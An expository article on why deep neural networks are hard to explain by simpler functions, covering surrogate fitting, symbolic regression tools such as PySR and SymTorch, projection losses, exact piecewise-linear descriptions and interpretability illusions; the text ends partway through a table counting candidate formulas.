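# Why it is hard to explain a deep neural network by a simpler function

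## What it means to explain a network by a function

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable constants. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog. A functional explanation of a network is a simpler description of the function that the network, or one of its parts, computes. The description may be a formula, a decision tree, a list of rules or a short program. Physicists already express much of their knowledge as simple functions, which is one reason they have done a good deal of the work on the subject.

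### The network as a function

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, write a network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a long list of parameters. Most of the parameters are weights, numbers that set how strongly one signal counts in the calculation of the next. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (a bias) to each result, and passes the results through a non-linear function. A common choice of non-linear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs are close to the desired outputs on a set of examples. Once training stops, the network is one fixed function.

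Anyone who has the weights can write out the network's function exactly as nested sums and ReLUs, a low-level description that Roberts and Yaida call "entirely manifest". But leading networks could already have more than 100 billion parameters when their book appeared, and a formula with that many constants is too long for a person to understand.

A tiny network shows what a useful restatement looks like. It has one input x and two ReLU neurons, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1, and its output is their sum. The network therefore computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|, the absolute value of x. This restatement is exact and shorter, and anyone who knows what an absolute value is can use it to predict the network's output for any input.

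### Four steps

Nobody can do that by algebra for a large network, so researchers fit a simpler function to it. This function is called a surrogate, which *Learning from learning machines* (2021) defines as a model of a model. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a target family, meaning the set of functions from which the surrogate may come: linear functions, say, or decision trees with at most ten leaves, or formulas built from a given list of operators.
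2. Choose an input distribution and an error measure. The input distribution fixes which inputs count and how often each one occurs. The error measure fixes how to score a disagreement, for instance by squaring the difference.
3. Search the family for the member with the smallest error.
4. Read the result, which means working out what the surrogate's terms stand for and what they imply about the network.

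Teaching slides from Politecnico di Torino (2024) divide the procedure into more steps and show where the labels come from. The surrogate may be trained on the network's own training inputs, but its labels are the network's predictions, so a label is correct only when the network's prediction is correct.

Let f be the network, G the target family, D the input distribution and L the error measure. The surrogate is the g in G that minimises the average of L(f(x), g(x)) over inputs x drawn from D. It is a projection of f onto G, by analogy with geometry, where projecting a point onto a plane means finding the nearest point on the plane.

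Each choice can change the explanation completely. Suppose we approximate the |x| network with a straight line, using squared error and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best line is the constant g(x) = 1/2, and someone who trusted it would conclude that the network ignores its input. If we restrict the inputs to the interval from 0 to 1, the best line is g(x) = x, which matches the network exactly there. The search found the best line both times, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of inputs.

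A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the network's. The flat line has a mean squared error of 1/12 and accounts for none of the variation in the network's output, while the line g(x) = x matches the network perfectly on the stretch where it was fitted but is badly wrong at x = −1. Inputs like x = −1, which differ from those used in the fitting, are called out of distribution. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, contrasts empirical fidelity with a stricter standard, functional equivalence, which requires g(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain of interest. How hard equivalence is to enforce depends heavily on the kinds of function involved. Most work on large networks requires only fidelity on a sample of inputs.

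*Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, found that rule sets and decision trees were the most common product of 273 studies that combine deep learning with symbolic explanations. About 29% of the studies extracted symbols from networks after training, while the others built symbolic knowledge into the training or design. Formulas are a less common target, but they show the difficulties most plainly, because finding a formula means determining the form of the function as well as its constants.

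### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression assumes a form, such as a straight line, and fits the constants. Symbolic regression searches over the forms too (*Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression*, 2025). It takes a table of inputs and outputs and looks for a short formula that reproduces the outputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) presents PySR, a widely used program for this, as a tool for working scientists.

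PySR stores each formula as an expression tree. One example, from *CP-Analyses with Symbolic Regression* (2025), is 1.4x₁ + sin x₂. The plus sign is at the top of the tree and has two branches. One leads to a multiplication sign with 1.4 and x₁ below it, and the other leads to the sine with x₂ below it. The tree has six nodes, and the number of nodes is the standard measure of a formula's complexity.

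The search then imitates evolution. PySR keeps several separate populations of formulas. Within a population, it draws a few formulas at random, usually two, and ranks them by a fitness score that combines accuracy with brevity. It selects the fittest with a set probability, so it sometimes selects a worse formula. It then changes a copy of the selected formula by mutation or crossover. A mutation alters, adds or removes a node, so 1.4x₁ + sin x₂ might become 1.4x₁ − sin x₂. A crossover swaps a branch with a branch of another formula. PySR may reject the changed formula, with a probability that depends on its fitness.

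After a round of such contests, the program simplifies the formulas, for example by rewriting x + x + x as 3x. It also adjusts the numerical constants without changing the shape of the tree, since the right shape with the wrong constants can score worse than a mediocre shape with good ones. *CP-Analyses with Symbolic Regression* points out that simplifying too often does harm, because the search can reach some good formulas only through a clumsy intermediate one, which simplification would remove. Formulas also occasionally migrate between populations.

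PySR returns a list of formulas, with the best one it found at each level of complexity. Those that no other formula beats on both accuracy and complexity make up the Pareto front. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) gives such a front for one part of a network trained to predict how particles move under an inverse-square force. Part of it appears below, without constant multipliers. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations of two particles, r is the distance between them, and m₂ is the mass of one of them.

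| Complexity | Form of the formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 0.0888 |
| 12 | Δx / r³ + constant | 0.0687 |
| 14 | m₂ Δx / r³ + constant | 0.0513 |
| 16 | m₂ (Δx + Δy) / r³ + constant | 0.0260 |
| 18 | m₂ (Δx + 0.59 Δy) / r³ + constant | 0.0128 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59 Δy) / r³ + constant | 0.0125 |

Someone still has to pick a row. PySR's default score is the drop in the logarithm of the error divided by the number of nodes added since the previous row. Going from 16 to 18 nodes halves the error, which gives a score of about 0.35. Going from 18 to 20 barely reduces it, which gives a score of about 0.01. The 18-node formula is therefore selected, and it has the form of an inverse-square force measured along a slanted direction. Choosing the lowest error instead would give the 20-node formula, which adds 0.06 to a mass for no apparent physical reason.

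### SymTorch: putting the formula in the network

Symbolic regression needs a table of inputs and outputs, which can come from any source. SymTorch, the open-source package that Tan and colleagues built on PySR, takes the table from inside a network built with PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. The user picks a component, which can be any part that turns one list of numbers into another, and puts a software wrapper around it. The user then runs sample data through the whole network while the wrapper records the component's inputs and outputs. PySR fits a separate formula to each output number. The user picks formulas from the Pareto fronts or accepts the default choice, and SymTorch runs them in place of the component. A single command restores the original. Tan and colleagues have tried this on networks that model the forces between simulated bodies, heat flow and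 chaotic motion, and on small language models.

Once a formula replaces a component, one can test it by running the whole network and measuring how much worse it performs. SymTorch also lets the remaining weights continue training around the formula, which recovers some of the lost performance. This is useful to an engineer, but the extra training changes the rest of the network, so good performance no longer shows that the formula matched the component it replaced.

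Other researchers are using the same approach. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (2026) replaces the learned transformations in networks for chemistry and materials with formulas. It also offers a variant that adds linear corrections to the formulas, though this makes the expression longer. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026) proposes doing the same for the parts of a mechanics network that represent inertia and potential energy. A closed formula would help in practice there because its derivatives, which the model needs at every step, would also be formulas.

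### What the surrogate is about

A surrogate for a whole network has named inputs, such as age, income and blood pressure, but it must cover everything the network does. A surrogate for one component has less to cover, but its variables are whatever signals reach that component. In the particle network these were positions, charges and masses, so the formulas were easy to understand. Deep inside a language model they are long lists of numbers that nobody has labelled. Tan and colleagues also warn that, without constraints, a network may spread a single relationship over several components, in which case a formula for any one of them captures only a fragment. Their remedy is a suitable inductive bias, a built-in preference for some functions over others that fit the data equally well. In practice they design the network so that one component must learn the force between two particles. High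 fidelity to a component also doesn't guarantee high fidelity to the network, because later layers can magnify a small error.

A toy model in economics or physics simplifies a real phenomenon, but a surrogate simplifies another model, as Páez (2024) stresses in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*. Suppose the true law behind some data is x², but the network, trained on too few examples, computes |x|. The surrogate |x| then has perfect fidelity to the network but is wrong about the world, and the true law would be a poor account of the network. Tan and colleagues cite a real case from Vafa and co-workers, who trained transformers (the type of network behind language models) on planetary motion. The transformers' predictions were accurate, but symbolic regression on those predictions gave force laws that varied from sample to sample, and none was Newton's. This was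 a failure for someone hoping to discover physics, though it may have been quite a good explanation of the network.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for how a model gets from inputs to outputs and "explainability" for whether one can connect what it has learned to existing knowledge of the subject. They hold that explainability depends on interpretability. So a formula that scientists recognise still needs a fidelity check before it counts as an account of the network.

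### Other kinds of explanation

Many explanations of networks do not state a function. Some methods, such as SHAP, score each input feature by how much it contributed to an output. Such a score can show that income mattered to a loan decision, but not what the decision would have been at a different income. LIME, which is often mentioned alongside SHAP, is closer to a functional explanation because it fits a linear surrogate to the network's behaviour near one chosen input. It follows the same four steps with a very narrow input distribution.

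Mechanistic interpretability looks for circuits, groups of internal parts that together carry out some recognisable operation. A circuit shows where and by what route a computation happens. Two networks could compute the same function through different circuits, and a functional explanation would not distinguish them. Roberts and Yaida instead try to explain why training produces one function and not another. They use the statistics of very many neurons, much as physicists derive the behaviour of steam from the behaviour of molecules. Such an explanation could hold for a whole class of networks without giving a formula for any of them.

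### Where the difficulties enter

Projecting a network's function onto a family of simpler functions loses information if the family doesn't contain the network's function. Even a perfect search then returns a different function, and the size of the gap between the two depends on the inputs and error measure chosen beforehand.

Searching for a simpler function is hard because there are many candidates and no smooth path between them. *Compositional Deep Learning* (2019) observes that a set of functions has no built-in notion of smoothness. This is why deep learning searches through weights instead. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the function, so training can reduce the error in small steps. The same method works for the constants in a formula but not for its structure, because there is no halfway point between a plus sign and a minus sign.

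Human preference affects both the choice of function family and the interpretation of the result. By default, SymTorch builds formulas from addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials. It counts a sine as three units of complexity, so 1.4x₁ + sin x₂ has a complexity of eight instead of the six it would have if a sine counted as one. Other defaults would favour other formulas. People interpreting the result also tend to assume identifiability, meaning that the evidence singles out one explanation.

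Easing one difficulty usually makes another worse. A larger target family can bring the surrogate closer to the network, but it also means more functions to search and more formulas for the reader to choose between.

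## What is lost when a network is replaced by a simpler function

A surrogate leaves out part of the network's function if it comes from a family that doesn't contain that function. For simple families, one can work out exactly which part it leaves out and how large that part is.

### The part that projection removes

For a network f and a target family G, the surrogate under squared error is the g* in G that minimises E[(f(x) − g(x))²], where E is the average over the input distribution. The mathematics is simplest when G is a linear family, meaning that adding two members, or multiplying a member by a constant, always gives another member. Straight-line functions form a linear family, and so do additive functions, which have the form a(x₁) + b(x₂). Decision trees with at most ten leaves don't, because the sum of two such trees may need more than ten leaves.

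Let r = f − g* be what the surrogate misses. For a linear family, E[r(x)h(x)] = 0 for every h in G. If this average were positive for some h, adding a small multiple of h to g* would bring it closer to the network, and if the average were negative, subtracting one would. Either way, g* wouldn't be the closest member of the family. So r is orthogonal to the family, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem follows. As long as the family includes the constants, the variance of the network's output equals the variance of the surrogate's output plus the variance of r. We can therefore speak of the share of the variance that a surrogate keeps.

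Any network that differs from f only by a part orthogonal to G has the same surrogate as f. For example, if the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, a network that computes x₁ + x₂ and one that computes x₁ + x₂ + 100x₁x₂ have the same best additive surrogate, x₁ + x₂. This surrogate matches the first network exactly but explains less than 0.1% of the variance of the second. A fidelity score would reveal the loss, but only its size. Changing the 100 to −100 changes neither the surrogate nor the score, even though it nearly reverses what the network does.

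Trees and formulas of limited length are not linear families, so the variance decomposition can fail for them, and there may be more than one closest member. For example, the closest two-leaf trees to |x| between −1 and 1 are one that splits the range at 0.618 and one that splits it at −0.618.

### One product on four sets of inputs

The function f = x₁x₂ is about the simplest in which inputs interact, since the effect of changing x₁ depends on x₂. When the inputs are independent, its best additive surrogate is the average of f over x₂ with x₁ held fixed, plus the average of f over x₁ with x₂ held fixed, minus the overall average, which would otherwise be counted twice.

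For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, all these averages are zero, because positive and negative values of x₂ cancel whatever x₁ is. The best additive surrogate is therefore g* = 0, which loses all the variance. A reader would conclude from it that neither input matters, although together they determine the output completely.

For inputs between 0 and 1, averaging over x₂ gives x₁/2, averaging over x₁ gives x₂/2, and the overall average is 1/4. The surrogate is therefore g* = x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4. The error, x₁x₂ − g*, equals (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) and has a variance of 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144. The variance of f is 7/144, so the surrogate keeps 6/7 of it, or about 86%. The table also covers inputs between 1 and 2, and inputs that vary between −1 and 1 but are always equal to each other.

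| Inputs | Best additive surrogate | Share of variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1, independent | 0 | none |
| 0 to 1, independent | x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4 | 6/7 (86%) |
| 1 to 2, independent | 3x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 9/4 | 54/55 (98%) |
| −1 to 1, always equal | x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 | all |

The network is the same in every row. Fidelity therefore depends on both the function and the input distribution, so a fidelity score means little without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

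A good score on one set of inputs also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Between −1 and 1, the surrogate fitted between 0 and 1 has a mean squared error of 49/144, about three times that of always answering zero. At x₁ = x₂ = −1, the network outputs 1 and the surrogate outputs −1.25. The interaction accounted for only a seventh of the variance on the narrower range, so leaving it out added little error there, but it accounts for all of the variance on the wider range.

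Here we control the inputs, but in reinforcement learning a surrogate that chooses actions also changes which inputs come next, so its score on the original network's inputs may not apply for long.

### Exact descriptions and their length

One way to avoid the loss is to choose a target family that contains the network's function. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves that a network built from ReLUs is equivalent to a list of linear classifiers, each valid in its own region of the input space.

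The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU neuron is either off or on for a given input. Across all inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons, each ReLU multiplies its input by 0 if it is off and by 1 if it is on. Each layer then only multiplies by a matrix and adds constants, so the layers combine into a single linear function. (In a classifier, a fixed final step turns this function's values into probabilities.) The inputs that produce a given pattern are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which specify whether each neuron's weighted sum is positive or negative. These inequalities define a convex polytope, a flat-sided region without dents. The |x| network has two pieces, −x to the left of zero and x to the right.

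A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N patterns. The real number can be far smaller, because the neurons in later layers depend on those in earlier ones. Chu and colleagues list the pieces that the training inputs fall into. For a network with 22 hidden neurons and two inputs, they found 266 pieces, compared with a possible maximum of about 4.2 million. They also examined two networks with ten hidden neurons each, for which the maximum is 1,024. The one that told ankle boots from bags in small photographs had 78 pieces, and the one that told coats from pullovers had 23.

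Those lists are exact but long. Each piece of a photograph network needs a coefficient for every one of 784 pixels and for both classes, so the 78 pieces take about 122,000 coefficients, nearly twenty times the network's roughly 6,300 weights. This is mostly because the list gives each piece its own coefficients, while in the network the pieces share weights. Training can shorten the lists. When Chu and colleagues allowed only non-negative weights and pushed many of them towards zero, the 78 pieces fell to 3 and the 23 to 18, with practically no change in test accuracy.

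It is also easy to build a network with an enormous number of straight pieces. The tent map, T(x) = 2relu(x) − 4relu(x − 1/2), rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a second copy produces two tents, because the inner map covers the range from 0 to 1 once as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and again, in reverse, as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Each further copy doubles the number of tents. Twenty copies need only 40 ReLU neurons but produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 straight pieces between 0 and 1. A list of these pieces, printed at fifty to the page, would fill about 21,000 pages.

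"Apply the tent map twenty times" describes that network just as exactly in one line. This description is short because a program can repeat a step, whereas a piecewise list has to give every piece separately. But we know the one-line version because we built the network that way. Someone who had only the weights, after training had scrambled them, would have to discover the repetition.

In a short post, *Are we Making Interpretability Hard for Ourselves?*, Thomas Walker says he thinks researchers should look at the exact function more often. He compares much interpretability work to estimating the slope of an unwieldy function by sampling a few points near the origin. The weights already give the exact function, so researchers could study it directly. He also argues that networks often generalise remarkably well, which suggests that their functions may be less complicated than people expect.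 He points to three fields that study the function itself. Spline theory deals with functions made by joining simple pieces. Tropical geometry uses an algebra based on taking maximums, which suits ReLUs. Singular learning theory examines how learning is affected by the many settings of the weights that give the same function.

The counts from Chu and colleagues give Walker some support, since the networks they trained had far fewer pieces than the upper bound allows, but those networks were tiny. Good generalisation also may not imply a simple function, because a network may generalise in another way.

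### Knowledge that may have no short form

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that what a network has learned may be impossible to describe briefly. It compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. People have tried for centuries to explain good Go play in instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the rules have a heavy tail, meaning that however many one writes down, those left out still contain a good deal of information about how to play better.

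Lillicrap and Kording then argue that recognising objects is more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. None of this follows from a general principle, and people know comparable facts about thousands of other kinds of object. A network that handles such a world has to store these facts. As evidence, Lillicrap and Kording cite work on compressing networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In 2019 engineers couldn't readily get these networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, or weights, and even the compressed versions were not readable. But the code that defines and trains such a network may take fewer than 100 lines. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how networks learn rather than what the finished weights compute.

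The figure of 100,000 reflects the methods engineers had at the time, and better methods might go further. No general procedure can find the shortest description of an object, so failing to compress a network doesn't prove that it can't be compressed. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may one day find an intermediate language in which trained networks are easy to describe, and they suggest looking for a proof if this is impossible.

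A long explanation can still be readable. An encyclopaedia doesn't compress into three rules, but anyone can look up balloons in it. If a network's knowledge were a long list of separate facts, a functional explanation of it could also be long but readable. The 100,000-number networks weren't like that, which suggests that length is only part of the problem.

The argument is easier to test on one component at a time, using the Pareto front. As the formulas grow, the error should drop steeply and then level off for a function like tic-tac-toe, but keep falling slowly with every added term for one like Go. The error for SymTorch's particle-force component levels off at 18 nodes, as expected for a function like tic-tac-toe. But Tan and colleagues had designed that component to learn a law of physics, which is the kind of function that has a short form. When they replaced layers of a language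 model with formulas, its predictions got worse. This fits Lillicrap and Kording's view, but the formulas were only one way of simplifying the layers.

*Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) explains how a network could predict well without learning anything simple. It distinguishes an ideal fit, which captures the rule that generated the data, from a direct fit, which uses many parameters to follow the data closely wherever there are enough examples. A direct fit can handle new cases that lie among the examples, but it has no rule for cases beyond them.

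The researchers trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5, and then tested it between −15 and 15. It predicted new points inside the training range as well as the true sine function did, but failed badly outside it. A network designed for sequences behaved similarly. After training on waves of 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, it could continue waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second, which the researchers had held back, but not at 1, 2, 5 or 6.

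If we used symbolic regression to fit a surrogate to the sine-wave network on inputs between −5 and 5, it would very likely return sin x with nearly perfect fidelity. Outside that range, the formula would still describe the function that produced the training data, but it would no longer describe the network. This is also the difficulty with Walker's inference, because the network generalises very well within the range of its examples without having learned the simple rule behind them.

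In a further test, Hasson and colleagues replaced the wave outside the central range with the path of a random walk and trained the same network on the whole stretch, which it also fitted. They say that no ideal model exists for the resulting function. Strictly speaking, if a computer program generated the random walk, the program and its starting number would be a short description. But nobody could hope to recover them from the network's outputs, so they would hardly help someone trying to explain the network.

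Hasson and colleagues chose the sine wave and the random walk to illustrate their point, but these examples don't show where a large working network lies between the two. They think the real world is mostly complicated. If so, a short surrogate for a whole network will usually lose information, and it is useful to know where those losses occur.

### A test on brackets and code

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) looked for such losses by comparing networks with simplified versions of themselves, first on familiar inputs and then on unfamiliar ones.

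Their main task was matching brackets. In a balanced sequence such as ([]){}, each closing bracket pairs with the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They trained small transformers on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. Each network had two layers with one attention head per layer. An attention head lets each position in a sequence draw information from earlier positions. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and a list called a key for each position it can draw on. It gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query well.

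The test was to predict closing brackets at least ten places after their partners. The researchers used three kinds of new sequence:

- sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, with different bracket types filled in;
- sequences with new patterns;
- sequences with deeper nesting than any in training.

The networks were perfect on the familiar patterns, almost perfect on the new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues also plotted the keys and queries in a few dimensions, which gave them a plausible account of how the networks match brackets. In this account, the first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. This resembles an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand.

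They then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways and left the rest of the network unchanged. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the few directions that best capture the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, as measured by squared error, and the method projects keys and queries onto those directions. Clustering replaces each key and each query with the nearest of a limited set of typical values, also computed from training sequences. One-hot attention uses no data and gives all the weight to the best-matching position, whereas the original gives a little weight to the others.

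On familiar patterns, a network simplified with SVD to four dimensions made the same final prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version differed from it considerably. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap. In both cases, someone who studied the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

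One-hot attention matched the original network on familiar and new patterns, but on deeper nesting it differed in the opposite direction, being slightly more accurate than the original. A single out-of-distribution test is therefore not enough, since testing only on new patterns would have missed that one-hot attention misdescribes the network on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues also compared the two networks' mistakes. The simplified network with eight dimensions failed in some sequences at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly. At shallower depths the two made similar mistakes, attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. The plots suggest that this happens because one of the main directions encodes whether a depth is odd or even, so depths 4 and 6 look alike along it. The simplified version kept such coarse features but lost finer ones that the network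 needs in unfamiliar cases.

The projection formula explains this. SVD keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation in the training sample, so it drops a feature that varies little there, which adds almost no error on that sample. The feature may still be decisive on other inputs, just as the interaction in x₁x₂ was minor between 0 and 1 but accounted for all the variation between −1 and 1. Friedman and colleagues give a similar explanation, and they think fitting the simplification on a wider range of inputs would close some of the gaps. It might not close all of them, because a network can represent a rare or difficult feature weakly even when it relies on that feature.

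The bracket task is artificial, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these on Java functions with at most three levels of nesting, then simplified one attention head at a time with SVD. On characters that the original network predicted correctly, the simplified networks agreed with it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go, which weren't in the training data. There was no visible gap in agreement between Java functions with at most three levels of nesting and more deeply nested ones. They suggest that in code written by people, other clues in the context also help to predict a bracket.

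The gap was small when predicting spaces and keywords, which nearby text largely determines, and larger when predicting closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one attention head had an especially large effect, lowering agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on an unfamiliar language. That head seems to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

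These are small networks and only two tasks, so we can't infer from the results how large the gap would be in a modern language model. The results also don't give a simplified account of a whole network, because only one piece changed at a time. Friedman and colleagues point out that simplifying many pieces together could easily make the gaps larger. The bracket experiment does show that a network with one simplified piece can agree almost perfectly with the original on familiar inputs and still disagree seriously on inputs that the original handles without difficulty.

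### The proxy fidelity problem

Researchers now use surrogates on a much larger scale. To study language models, they often train sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rebuild a model's internal signals from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then examine the features instead of the signals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, lists the "proxy fidelity problem" as one of the field's open questions. The problem is how to tell whether a surrogate works the way the original does or merely gives similar results.

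According to the review, a stand-in may rebuild the network's signals accurately but compute them differently. It may then contain features and circuits that don't exist in the original, and lack some that do. Barez and colleagues give the example of a search for circuits that produce deception. Even if researchers find none in the stand-in, the original could still contain one.

A functional explanation doesn't have to meet this standard, because it only has to match the network's outputs. But the two problems are connected when the outputs are known to match only on a sample of inputs, because two different computations that agree on the sample have no particular reason to agree elsewhere. The bracket networks are an example of such a disagreement.

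Barez and colleagues call the step from a low-level network to a model that people can read "inherently lossy", and add that nobody knows how much is lost. Measuring the loss properly would require understanding the original network, which the simpler model was supposed to make possible. Differences in outputs are somewhat easier to measure, because one can run the network on new inputs and compare its outputs with the simpler model's, though not for every possible input.

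The review suggests two ways to compare a stand-in's computation with the network's. The first is to intervene on both. Researchers copy an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another, make the corresponding change in the stand-in, and check whether both outputs change in the same way. This can reveal differences that comparing outputs without intervening would miss. The second is to prove a limit on how far the two computations can differ, given how well the stand-in rebuilds the signals. Barez and colleagues present such a proof as a direction for research, so for now the evidence has to come from tests.

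### Making the region smaller

A simple function that can't match the network everywhere may still match it in a small region. LIME uses linear surrogates for this purpose. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, fits a formula instead and includes real data points from the neighbourhood along with artificial ones.

Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on eight standard tabular datasets, six for classification and two for regression. They trained a network on each dataset, fitted both surrogates around each of five randomly chosen points, and compared the surrogates with the network on 500 new points from the neighbourhood. For classification, they also compared the predicted probabilities at the chosen point. SLIME was closer to the network on all eight datasets, averaged over the five points. LIME's predicted probability was clearly closer to the network's at only one of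 the 30 classification points, which came from a dataset on adult incomes.

The results for individual points are worse. For the tables of house prices and concrete strength, Tan and colleagues report a weighted R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant set at the network's average output. LIME scored below zero at nine of the ten points, with a low of −74. SLIME scored below zero at four. At one of those four, SLIME produced a short formula for house prices, 1.43x₀/x₅ − 0.36x₂. If the table's columns are in their usual order, prices in this formula rise with income per household member and fall with the number of rooms. The formula scored −0.17, so a constant would have described the network better near that point.

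Linearity alone can't explain LIME's low scores. Constants are linear functions, so the best linear surrogate for a set of inputs does at least as well as any constant on those inputs. A score of −74 therefore means that LIME's line was not the best linear fit to the test inputs. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings but chose the test neighbourhood using the same nearest-neighbour estimate that SLIME uses. That mismatch probably explains part of SLIME's advantage, though it is hard to tell how much from ten points.

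Inside each polytope, a ReLU network is already a linear classifier, so that classifier can be used as an exact alternative to a fitted surrogate. Chu and colleagues compared these linear pieces with LIME on 600 test images from each of their two photograph tasks. LIME's predictions differed somewhat from the network's for boots and bags and drastically for coats and pullovers, where some fell outside the range from 0 to 1 and so couldn't be probabilities. The linear pieces matched the network on every image. We also know where each piece applies, which we don't for a fitted surrogate. But that region may be tiny. In the twenty-fold tent map, each piece covers less than a millionth of the input range.

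A local surrogate can explain a single case, such as why a bank's network refused an applicant and what effect a slightly higher income would have had. It does not describe the function as a whole, and shrinking the region it covers doesn't always increase the share of the variance it captures. The additive surrogate for x₁x₂ captures a growing share as the region shrinks around x₁ = x₂ = 1, but it captures none around x₁ = x₂ = 0, however small the region, because the product has no additive part there. The absolute error still becomes very small, which may be all that a practical user needs.

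### When the formula predicts better than the network

A formula that only approximates a network can also be more accurate than the network. Tan and colleagues found this with the Lorenz system, three short equations whose solutions are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start soon become large ones.

The data came from a single long simulated path, whose three coordinates were mixed at random into ten numbers. A network was trained on the first half of the path to predict how fast each of the ten numbers was changing, and was tested on the second half. Its first layer compressed the ten numbers to three, a middle part with two hidden layers computed the rates of change, and a last layer converted the result back to ten numbers. Symbolic regression then replaced the middle part with three formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

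On the second half of the path, the network had a mean squared error of 8.18 and the formulas had 15.65. Both are tiny next to the variance of 8,631, but the formulas were clearly worse. Adjusting the first and last layers to the formulas reduced the formulas' error to 12.66. But when Tan and colleagues averaged over 200 new paths with random starting points, the formulas had a substantially lower error than the network, with or without the adjustment. They think the network was fitted too closely to its one training path and learned a patchwork of rules that don't carry over to others. Small errors can also build up from step to step along a chaotic path, which increases the effect of a poor rule.

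A short formula made of sums and products cannot reproduce every quirk of the network's patchwork function. The Lorenz equations are also made of sums and products, however, and what the formulas left out seems to have been mostly the network's mistakes. One-hot attention had a similar effect on deeply nested brackets. Both simplifications happened to suit their tasks, but Friedman and colleagues found that simplifications fitted to the training data usually made generalisation worse.

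The Lorenz result is useful to a scientist who wants predictions or clues to the underlying law, but not to someone who wants to know what the network computes. If the formulas are close to the truth on the new paths and the network is far from it, the formulas' greater accuracy makes them less faithful to the network. Anyone who used them to predict the network's behaviour there would miss the failures that matter most in deciding whether to trust it.

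The formulas aren't quite the Lorenz equations either. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the network's arbitrary coordinates and its imperfect model of the dynamics. Coordinates can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three formulas contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations never multiply more than two variables together, and no linear change of coordinates can alter that.

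## Searching for the right formula: too many candidates and no smooth path

A family of formulas may contain an excellent surrogate that nobody can find. The number of formulas grows so quickly with their length that a computer can try every short one but only a tiny fraction of the longer ones. Improving a formula in small steps doesn't reliably lead to the right one either.

### Counting the formulas

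Suppose formulas are built from four operators (addition, subtraction, multiplication and division) and three symbols (x₁, x₂ and the number 1). Each operator joins two branches of the expression tree, so a tree with n operators has n + 1 leaves. The number of possible shapes for such a tree is the Catalan number Catalan(n). Each operator position can hold any of the four operators, and each leaf can hold any of the three symbols, so there are Catalan(n) × 4ⁿ × 3ⁿ⁺¹ trees.

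| Operators | Shapes | Trees | Time to try them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36 | an instant |
| 5 | 42 | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 16,796 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 99 years |
| 15 | 9,694,845 | 4.5 × 10²³ | 14 billion years |

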